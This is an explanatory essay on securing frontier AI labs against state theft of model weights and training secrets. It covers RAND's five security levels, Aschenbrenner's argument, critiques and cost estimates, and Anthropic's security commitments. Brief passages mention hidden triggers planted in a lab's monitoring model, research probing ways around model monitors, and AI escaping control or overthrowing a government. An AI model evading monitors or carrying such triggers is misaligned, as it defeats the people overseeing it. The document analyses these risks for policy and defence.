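# Can and should frontier AI labs be secured against theft by states?

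## RAND's five security levels and the 2024 call to lock down the labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Since 2024, researchers, officials and the labs themselves have argued over whether these companies can stop a determined government from stealing their models, and whether they should pay what that would cost. The second question depends on how much harm a theft would do and what the labs would have to give up to prevent one. Two publications shaped the debate. RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, released a technical report on May 30, 2024. On June 4, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay with a chapter on locking down the labs.

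### What a thief gets

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and they represent everything the model has learned, according to RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

The copy is worth so much because nearly all the expense comes before the file exists. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which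 defines how the weights fit together, but RAND considered it easier to steal than the weights and thought an attacker might work it out from them.

Once a model's weights are on someone else's machines, the lab can no longer monitor their use, refuse a request, close an account or take the copy back. By 2024 RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a top model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024.

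Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the algorithmic secrets needed to build the next model. These secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, and a person can carry them out of a lab in their head. RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most of its users never need direct access to the file.

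### Five attackers, five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It drew on the interviews and the published record to compile 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. Some are routine, such as phishing or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others are methods of intelligence services, such as planting a job candidate, bribing an employee, reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions, or using a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the defender. The most extreme are armed break-in and military takeover.

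The experts then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker. RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker could realistically carry out the attack that the measure counters. Eight of the 38 attack vectors were feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company that thinks only about criminals may never plan for them.

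| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
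| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL5 than at SL4, and RAND is less confident in the defense. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most SL4-type operations, while a system at SL5 could plausibly stop most SL5-type operations. So SL5, usually called "state-proof" security, does not guarantee protection against states. RAND also thought that the top cyber powers could each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, while only a handful of targets face SL5-type operations. Whether a lab needs SL5 therefore depends a good deal on how high a priority it is for a foreign government.

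At SL3 the main worry is an employee, or an intruder who has taken over an employee's account. Staff reach the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and the lab runs a program to detect insider threats.

SL4 moves trust from software to hardware. One measure is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because the file is so large, the cap makes theft slow. At 100 kilobytes a second, a terabyte would take about 116 days to get out. Another measure is confidential computing, which protects data inside the processor while the processor works on it.

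SL5 adds an air gap, which physically separates a network from all outside networks. It also adds supervision of everyone who has access and protection equal to what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence. The required number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND said that SL5 was not possible at the time and that reaching it would likely require help from national security agencies. The hardest problem is that labs earn money by serving customers over the internet, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It recommended developing special hardware that would let labs serve customers without exposing a model's weights.

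RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the upper levels more than the table suggests. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They argued heatedly over output caps, which some considered cheap and very effective and others considered useless and harmful to normal work. They also disagreed about whether a lab must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. RAND presented the levels as a way to match defenses to attackers and did not specify which level a given model needs.

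### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner did say which level the labs needed. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Kannegieter (2024) pointed out in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner was raising millions for an investment fund based on the same forecasts as his essay. That is a reason to check the forecasts, but it doesn't affect whether his security argument is coherent.

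He began by arguing that the labs' defenses were barely better than an ordinary startup's. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, there were hardly any background checks, and researchers discussed their work at San Francisco parties. Much of this was insider testimony that outsiders could not check. His better evidence came from Google, which he thought was probably the best defended lab. Google DeepMind had published a security scale running from 0 to 4, and he took the company to be admitting that it was at level 0. In a separate case, US prosecutors accused a Google employee of pasting source code into Apple Notes on a work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

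He contrasted such defenses with the record of state espionage. Spies had penetrated an air-gapped atomic program, altered Google's source code and taken 22 million security clearance files from the US government. This is the best-supported step in the argument, since RAND independently listed severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear program, all of which had invested heavily in security.

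Aschenbrenner conceded that a stolen GPT-4 would do little for China. He feared a later theft, once a model can do the work of an AI researcher. A state that copied the weights then could run many such researchers and have them build better models, which would build better ones in turn, a process known as an intelligence explosion. The United States would lose a lead of years. The thief would need a great many chips and the electricity to run them, and Aschenbrenner thought China could have both because he expected it to build power and data centers faster than the United States.

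He thought algorithmic secrets already mattered because the labs were then working out the methods that later models would use. He estimated that better algorithms raise the useful output of a given amount of computing by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, or 100 over four years. He valued the secrets at 10 to 100 times China's computing power, more than he thought export controls on chips were worth. Research that RAND later cited supports the annual rate. It found that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. His inference from that rate to the value of a theft is weaker, because a spy gains only the part of this progress that rivals have not read in a paper or discovered for themselves. The factor of 100 is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

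Aschenbrenner finally connected espionage with safety. A lab one or two years ahead could pause for six months if its models behaved dangerously, but if it led by only one or two months, any pause would give the lead to a rival that might take less care. He therefore presented security as a condition for everything else a cautious lab might want to do. His historical precedent was the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements on graphite. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, had nothing to check their result against, and turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project.

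His list of requirements resembles SL5 and openly draws on RAND's work. He wanted air-gapped data centers, guarded like military bases, for both training and inference (running finished models). Researchers would work in secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use, after intensive vetting and under constant monitoring. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would keep trying to break in. He thought the labs could begin with the habits of secretive trading firms and tighten security as foreign espionage grew, since China had probably not yet grasped what AI would become. He accepted that these measures would slow the labs and thought they were worth it.

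Aschenbrenner argued that only a government can finish securing the labs, because it can investigate employees in depth, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's experience of state attacks. An unnamed security expert had told him that even a private crash program would probably fail if China made the theft its first priority, and that getting the odds of theft below ten percent would take something close to a government project. RAND's finding supports the more modest conclusion that agencies can share intelligence with a private company, test its defenses and give its staff security clearances. The evidence for going further and making it a government project is one anonymous estimate, and the stolen clearance files on Aschenbrenner's own list were taken from the government.

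### The forecasts and what stands without them

He wrote that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, which means by June 2026 at the latest. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at complex knowledge work, around 2027.

The first is almost impossible to check from outside. Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, whom Varun (2026) quotes in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counts the prediction that Chinese spies would target AI companies among those that came true, but being targeted does not mean losing the key secrets. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024 by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without a break-in,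 so the accusation does not confirm that spies took the training methods. A lack of public cases would not show that no theft had occurred either, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

His description of weak defenses has held up better. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that outside researchers combined a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's login system and reached internal systems in less than three days. They got into an internal code repository and then told the company about the flaws, according to *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Code contains many algorithmic secrets, but reaching it is different from stealing terabytes of weights, and one break-in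 at one lab is not enough to judge the whole industry. Still, the researchers did this with a commercial AI model and a few days of work, far less than the resources in RAND's SL4 row.

The forecast date for AGI was still unresolved in December 2026. Kannegieter objected in August 2024 that language models could not reason, invented facts and would run short of training data, but the test scores behind those objections are long out of date. Other forecasters have predicted dates near the same year, with less confidence. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named 2027 as the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. A mid-2026 review, *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source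 models would fade. That error matters for security because a stolen secret is worth less when good models are free to download.

Kannegieter's policy point has held up better than his technical one. If AGI is three years away, a government can justify almost anything, from nationalizing labs to shutting out foreign researchers. If it is a decade further off, there is time for safety research and for building trust between states, and desperate measures become unnecessary. Aschenbrenner would reply that security has a long lead time, because secure data centers need new hardware and several rounds of trial and error. RAND agreed that some SL5 measures could take years. A later date for AGI therefore reduces the pressure, but there is still reason to start early.

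Most of the remaining argument is conditional and does not depend on the 2027 date. Weights are easy to copy if someone can reach them, capable states have broken into better-guarded places, and strong security takes years to build. If a model can one day automate AI research, a lab that waits until that year to start building its defenses will be too late. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, argued along these lines in November 2026, speaking as a private citizen. According to Patel's summary of the interview in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he wants labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure both weights and secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the system partway through an intelligence explosion, and it would then be too risky for the labs to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano saw a one-in-three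 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Someone who thinks the chance is one in thirty could accept the same reasoning and still reject the pause.

### Can a lab keep an idea secret?

Aschenbrenner thought labs could protect their algorithmic secrets. He estimated that perhaps a few dozen people at a lab need the details of a given breakthrough, and that a lab can vet, separate and watch that many. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, whose employees could reveal the firm's most valuable secrets in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. But those firms mainly fear competitors, who, unlike states, cannot tap phones nationwide or threaten an employee's relatives.

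Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. Most carry over from RAND's earlier work on model weights, but six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and the knowledge that former employees take with them. The paper also sets out five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights.

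They found ideas harder to protect than weights, starting near the bottom of the scale. At SL2, a lab keeps its weights on servers and off laptops, which eliminates entire kinds of attack. This doesn't work for ideas, which can leak through conversation. The attention mechanism behind nearly all modern language models is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The experts judged that even amateurs could exploit several routes, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these rely on the defender's mistakes and need little skill.

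The main defense is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that no one person holds all of it. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third adds formal compartments with access lists, and the fourth separates them cryptographically, so that even a spy who gets hired sees only one area. At the fifth, the lab bars anyone from belonging to two of the most sensitive compartments, ends remote work on the protected ideas, restricts travel, and may house staff on site. These rules interfere with research because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

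Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the challenge is "not intractable", meaning that practical steps can substantially reduce the risk. But they described complete isolation of ideas as extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. This supports Aschenbrenner's call for better protection more than his confidence that the secrets will hold against a state. His few dozen people may also be too few, since many techniques are useless until a wider group of engineers can apply them. Defense is somewhat easier because some ideas give an advantage for only weeks before others find them or something better replaces them, so a lab can save its strictest rules for ideas that last longer.

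Experts from the intelligence world mostly regarded soundproofed and shielded rooms as essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Some people stressed the need for strong security and others stressed how much it would harm productivity and culture, but neither group generally denied the other's point.

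## Objections over cost, secrecy and government control, 2024 to 2025

Security rules strict enough to stop a state would slow research, and could slow safety research more than other work. Much safety research involves probing the most capable model available, for example by trying different kinds of safety training on it or looking for ways around the systems that monitor it. Many people need broad access to the model to do this, and each of them gives a thief another possible way in. Under rules close to SL5, researchers would wait for approval before many experiments. They also could not take large amounts of data out of the secure network, because it might reveal too much about the weights. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, depends on such data.

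Some measures could weaken security at first. SL5 sharply limits outside software, so a lab would have to write its own versions of many tools. New tools with few users tend to contain more undiscovered flaws than popular ones, and each engineer hired to write them is another person who could plant one on purpose.

A company building something capable of extreme harm could still consider the burden of this security justified, but its competitors may not accept the same burden. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, thought market incentives might get some companies to SL4 but no further. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report by Harris and Harris (2025), a former OpenAI researcher guessed that OpenAI's leaders expected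 at most a light punishment for bad security, whereas falling behind would lose them their chance at power.

Aschenbrenner agreed that a 10 percent slowdown from tighter security could hurt a single lab. He called this a commons problem because each lab gains by skipping security, but the country would be better off if every lab adopted it. He argued that working at 90 percent speed is clearly better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. He also thought that labs would lose less time by tightening security gradually than by doing it all at once when the government insisted. But he compared only total theft with no theft, and the 10 percent figure was an assumption.

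### A worked example

A calculation with less extreme numbers shows how much depends on each assumption. The figures here are illustrative.

Suppose a lab leads its closest foreign rival by 12 months, and a theft would erase the lead. Without strict security, the chance of theft is 80 percent, so the expected lead is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months. Strict security cuts the chance of theft to 30 percent but slows the lab's progress by 10 percent over 24 months, which shortens its lead by 2.4 months. The expected lead is then 0.7 × (12 − 2.4), or about 6.7 months.

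If the lead is small enough, the delay from strict security outweighs the protection. If L is the lead, c the delay, p the chance of theft without strict security and q the chance with it, strict security is worthwhile when (1 − q)(L − c) is greater than (1 − p)L. The break-even lead is c(1 − q)/(p − q), or about 3.4 months when c is 2.4 months, p is 0.8 and q is 0.3.

| Assumption, starting from a 12-month lead | Expected lead with security | Break-even lead |
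|---|---|---|
| 10% slowdown, theft falls from 80% to 30% | 6.7 months | 3.4 months |
| 10% slowdown, theft falls from 80% to 60% | 3.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 30% slowdown, theft falls from 80% to 30% | 3.4 months | 10.1 months |
| 40% slowdown, theft falls from 80% to 30% | 1.7 months | 13.4 months |

Without security, the expected lead is 2.4 months in every row. Even fairly weak protection is worth a 10 percent slowdown, but with a 12-month lead, security is no longer worth the slowdown once it exceeds about 36 percent. Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore depends more on the slowdown being moderate than on the security being excellent.

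The same 2.4-month delay looks worse to a lab with a domestic competitor two months behind. If only the leader adopts strict security, it drops to second place, and a foreign spy can steal from the competitor instead. The leader then loses its lead without protecting the country's advantage. This is a good reason to apply any security requirement to all frontier labs at once.

The calculation leaves out several things. Harris and Harris argue that a thief could end up ahead, because it would add the stolen work to its own discoveries and still have its research budget to spend. Terrorists or a small state could do great harm with a stolen model without affecting anyone's lead. Both points favor security, and even SL3 would help against terrorists. The calculation also omits sabotage, since a cap on outgoing data does little to stop an attacker from corrupting incoming data, perhaps by planting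 a hidden trigger in the model that a lab uses to monitor its other models. Finally, the example treats a longer lead as good in itself, which critics of the race dispute.

### Does the security argument create the race?

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Deogin (2024) objected to how Aschenbrenner framed the problem. The essay uses securitization theory, which describes how issues become matters of security. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something, such as a nation. If the relevant audience accepts this, normally unacceptable measures become acceptable. Deogin considers the choice of what to protect decisive. Aschenbrenner mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and he presents China, more than the technology, as the threat.

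Deogin relied on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone hole. Sears found that great powers generally failed to contain a threat when they treated it as a contest between nations. Deogin feared that the same would happen with AI, and that a country that believes it must win will race even without a real competitor. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb effort had failed, and during the Cold War it feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

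Stephen Clare replied in the comments that Deogin treated the matter as a choice between stories and overlooked the role of incentives. Aschenbrenner had argued that a treaty would be unstable because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive advantage. Deogin conceded that Aschenbrenner had considered the alternatives slightly more than the essay allowed. Sears's cases don't settle the disagreement. Nuclear weapons offered a military advantage that ozone-depleting chemicals did not, so incentives could explain both how governments framed these problems and how well they handled them.

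In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race is extremely dangerous for everyone in it because it raises the risk of great-power war, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. They therefore described the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Which description fits depends on how likely the winner is to survive winning the race.

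Restraint also requires a way to check on the other side. Deogin suggested that good enough mutual surveillance could expose a secret project. Securing labs against states would make such surveillance harder, so it could undermine an agreement unless inspectors or monitoring devices replaced spies. Harris and Harris reported that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They thought tamper-proof monitoring built into chips might eventually make an agreement possible but was years away.

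Their own proposal gives some support to Deogin's fear. They concluded that defense alone could not protect a national superintelligence project and that it would need offensive operations from the start, including efforts to disrupt Chinese AI projects. They accepted that this risked escalation but thought the existing course did too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the likely response. States that feel threatened by a rival's bid for dominance may sabotage it, through anything from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centers. The paper suggests that the threat of such sabotage could deter everyone from bidding for dominance.

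Deogin's essay accepted better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of weights as "normal politics", meaning ordinary policy with open debate about costs. Much of RAND's scale could fit that description, and ordinary regulation already requires strict employee screening in civilian nuclear power. SL5 fits less easily because it probably requires help from intelligence agencies, which bring their own secrecy and priorities.

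### Who watches a closed lab?

Secrecy also hides a lab's mistakes from people who might catch them. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that by default only a few dozen people would check whether the most advanced systems were safe. A similarly small number of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to heed, and they would be reluctant to consult outsiders, who might leak information. They might lose control of the system if they misjudged it, and would hold unprecedented power if they didn't. The essay notes that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from Stalin, so secrecy can prevent domestic oversight without keeping information from a foreign government.

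The essay proposes a compromise in which labs would publish what their best internal models can do and why they consider them safe, employees could publicly criticize that reasoning, and at least 10,000 outside researchers could use the models under heavy monitoring. The weights would be kept from terrorists. This works because a lab can reveal what a model does without revealing how to build it or releasing the weights. But it conflicts with SL5's air gap, because thousands of remote users need a connection. Until better hardware exists, a lab would have to give up some scrutiny or some protection, perhaps by bringing fewer outside researchers into a secure site.

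Governments could make the concentration of power worse by merging the labs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) found the effect of a merger on security unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to do it, but it might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew very large, it could have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller labs combined. Forethought considered a merger more likely to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

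The political drawbacks were easier to identify. Competing labs have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct and a commercial reason to sell good models widely. A single project would remove both checks and work more closely with the government, making it easier for a small group to seize power. Forethought tentatively concluded that centralization would probably do more harm than good. It saw no reason in principle why the government could not secure several labs, though it acknowledged that its analysis was not written by security experts. If that is right, the case for state-proof security does not require a single national project.

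### Who pays and who commands?

The main proposals from 2024 and 2025 all combine public and private work, because neither companies nor governments have everything they need. Ladish argued that governments have the best attackers, whom a lab needs to test its defenses. Governments can also guard buildings and screen staff in ways that employment law may not allow companies to. Technology companies have more of the best defenders, understand the models better and can pay higher salaries. He wanted some form of public-private partnership but had no detailed plan, and he worried about a government monopoly over such a powerful technology.

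The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published a more detailed plan by people who had worked on RAND's weight-security report. They argued that the market underinvests in security because companies bear only part of the harm. For example, if a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model to use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits would not fall. They proposed a national sprint toward SL5, led from the White House. Agencies would study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, build small prototypes that run finished models, and then build full-scale sites. The government would own these sites and partners would help operate them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would stage attacks on important AI systems every quarter.

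IFP wanted to have security measures ready without necessarily using them at once, an approach it called "optionality". This avoids most of the slowdown while models are not yet dangerous enough to justify it. Optionality works best for things with long lead times, such as hardware and buildings, and less well for a research team's habits and culture. Staff who have never worked under strict rules will find that the rules block ordinary tasks, and a lab that introduces the rules in a crisis will face pressure to grant exceptions.

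Harris and Harris wanted a larger commitment. After a year of interviewing more than 100 specialists, they concluded that a secure superintelligence project would need entirely new data centers, because existing ones probably could not be retrofitted. They proposed that the Energy Department supervise the project while private labs did the daily work. Investors would fund better models and share the profits, and the government would pay for security, control of the AI and oversight. Major decisions would follow the model of the nuclear chain of command, with several people signing off. They recognized that oversight, which takes time and requires information, would conflict with the need to act quickly and limit who knows what for security. They wanted researchers to have protected channels to the project's overseers but left open who would have the power to stop the project.

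The report's most useful point about theft is that a physical attack can make it easier. If a rival destroys the secure data center, the lab must either stop work or move it to a less secure one. A former special forces operator said that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site, and the site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The cheapest versions of the attack would be easy to block. Much of the report relies on unnamed sources and redacted passages, so outsiders cannot check its claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab.

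The published estimates of time and money have similarly thin foundations.

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish | Up to five years of research for SL5 | RAND's interim report |
| Ladish | About a third of an AI company's budget for SL5 | His own guess |
| Harris and Harris | At least 1.5 to 2 years to reach SL4 | One unnamed security expert who works with the labs |
| Harris and Harris | Well over $300 billion a year for a national project | Expected 2025 spending by the largest cloud companies, plus an unspecified amount for security and oversight |
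| IFP | 2 to 3 years for a coordinated sprint toward SL5 | Proposed schedule |
| IFP | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 sites | No calculation given |

The $300 billion figure is mostly the cost of building AI, which companies were already paying, so it is a poor guide to the price of security. IFP's figure of tens of billions is closer. That is a large sum for one lab but modest compared with the cloud companies' annual spending. A third route would be to share the design work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a nonprofit effort in which more than 50 participants from labs, data centers, chip suppliers and national security are drawing up a technical plan.

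Sceptics think all of these plans promise too much. If "state-proof" means that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years, they doubt that any measures could achieve this for a file in daily use, since the people and machines that use the file must be able to reach it. They also expect companies to reject the isolation and supply-chain rules as unworkable, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. Harris and Harris themselves wrote that perfect security is impossible. They wanted defenses good enough to reveal who was behind an attack on a data center, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate.

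If the sceptics are right that labs cannot be made state-proof, that does not settle whether labs should try to become much harder to steal from. Even weak protection can be worth a moderate slowdown, as in the worked example. Partial security also reduces the number of groups able to steal a model, and a state that succeeds has its own reasons to keep the copy from terrorists.

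## What the labs promised and built, 2025 to December 2026

Much of the public evidence about what protections a lab can build comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the step as a precaution, because Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable but could no longer rule it out.

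On security, the standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The main measures limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, controlled changes to those systems, restricted the software on staff computers and required two people to authorize sensitive actions. RAND lists a physical cap on outgoing data among its SL4 measures, so a lab may exceed its overall security level on one measure and fall short of it on another.

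Anthropic aimed these measures at attackers who do not work for a state. That makes sense if the main danger is a terrorist using a stolen model for advice on weapons. The measures do little to prevent the theft Aschenbrenner feared, in which a state copies a model that can do AI research.

### Do the cloud companies' staff count as insiders?

Anthropic runs Claude in data centers that belong to Amazon and Google. On the day it announced that Microsoft would host Claude too, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop attackers including criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard excluded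 state programs that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase the harm these excluded groups could do.

Habryka's argument rested on the threat from corporate spies. A senior executive at a cloud company could order a team to take Claude's weights, and the team would have unrestricted access to the buildings, the network and the access logs. Competent attackers with unlimited physical access to a machine can usually extract what is in its memory. Anthropic had published a paper on the protections that would prevent this, and Habryka believed that ordinary data centers lacked most of them. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy, though he did not think the choice was especially reckless.

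Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 applied to cloud deployments without exception. He later pointed to a policy change of May 14, 2025, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, thought that "insider" could naturally include people at partner companies. Habryka answered that almost everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider reading would raise the number of exempted people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000.

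Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access. He also came to a narrower reading, under which ASL-3 should still protect against partner staff who have physical access to the machines but no authorization to use the weights. He believed Anthropic was well protected against them. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro hardware, which gives Amazon's operators no way to access a customer's data, and an outside audit that found no gaps in it. Habryka replied that people with enough time alone with a machine have a long record of breaking such protections.

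Habryka himself put the chance at about 6 percent that any of the three cloud companies would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year. A foreign intelligence service has a stronger motive and could recruit a technician at one of these companies. The May 2025 change also excluded insiders compromised by a state from the ASL-3 standard, so on any reading Anthropic had not promised to protect against that route. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied the standard, which makes ASL-3 less useful as an independent measure of progress.

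### The commitment Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it, whatever other labs did, not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards and security kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, ended that commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter on its own.

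That second list includes the higher security bar. For AI that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that stolen weights would not lead to catastrophe, even in the hands of a group backed by a leading state. It thinks this would probably require roughly SL4 security. It recommends about the same for models that could help well-resourced teams create new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's own plans for research-automating models include exploratory security projects, central logs of AI development and regular risk reports that outsiders review, but they name no security level.

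SL4 is a surprisingly low bar for a model that can automate AI research. RAND designed SL4 to defend against a leading state's standard operations, and such a model is an obvious candidate for a top-priority operation. Anthropic gives itself some flexibility by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attacker.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps the reference to SL4 and defines the trigger more exactly. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The trigger is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing normally multiply a lab's effective resources by nine in a year, a doubled pace would multiply them by 9 × 9, or 81.

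The February change can look like a broken promise. The old commitment was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when it became hard to keep, and the company dropped it before that happened. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful labs continue, "has not yet arisen". It also already had competitors when it made the commitment.

Anthropic's defence is that catastrophic risk depends on all the developers together. If one of them pauses to build protections, Anthropic argues, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research. For theft, the argument works best when several labs have equally dangerous models, because a spy can steal from the least protected one. A lab with a clear lead can't make this argument, because a thief can't get an equally dangerous model anywhere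 else.

Anthropic did keep a conditional version of the commitment, under which it aims to follow the recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers do the same. It has also asked for legislation, and the framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June counts the unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made promises with a similar structure. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared frontier developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It reported that each developer commits to protecting its weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves as its models become more dangerous. The policies also set conditions for halting development or deployment if the protections are inadequate. If one lab halts, a rival may continue, which is the difficulty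 Anthropic cited. Anthropic's example also shows that a lab can withdraw such a condition before having to act on it.

### A prototype of an isolated lab

Anthropic has replaced the old commitments with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals on which it grades itself. One goal was to try out extreme security through "moonshot" research. By April 2026 Anthropic had started work on a mock secure research environment and a method for verifying which model produced a given output.

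On May 5 the company moved the deadline for the first phase from May 15 to September 30 to put the resources into ordinary hardening. It added that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. This judgment was discouraging because the company was already working on the idea, though it had not yet built the prototype.

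By October 19 Anthropic had prototyped its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices. It had also examined the systems that would take longest to adapt for air-gapped operation. Most of the effort went into building test environments and running real kinds of work in them to see how much productivity would fall. Anthropic listed the controls it would need, began introducing them in its actual systems and planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future.

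Anthropic left out matching physical security because it gave other work priority. Guards, supervised access and secure buildings are a large part of SL5, so the prototype tests the network and software more than a lab's ability to resist theft by a state. Anthropic also published no figure for lost productivity, so the size of the slowdown, on which the case for strict security largely depends, is still a guess. The company itself judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal.

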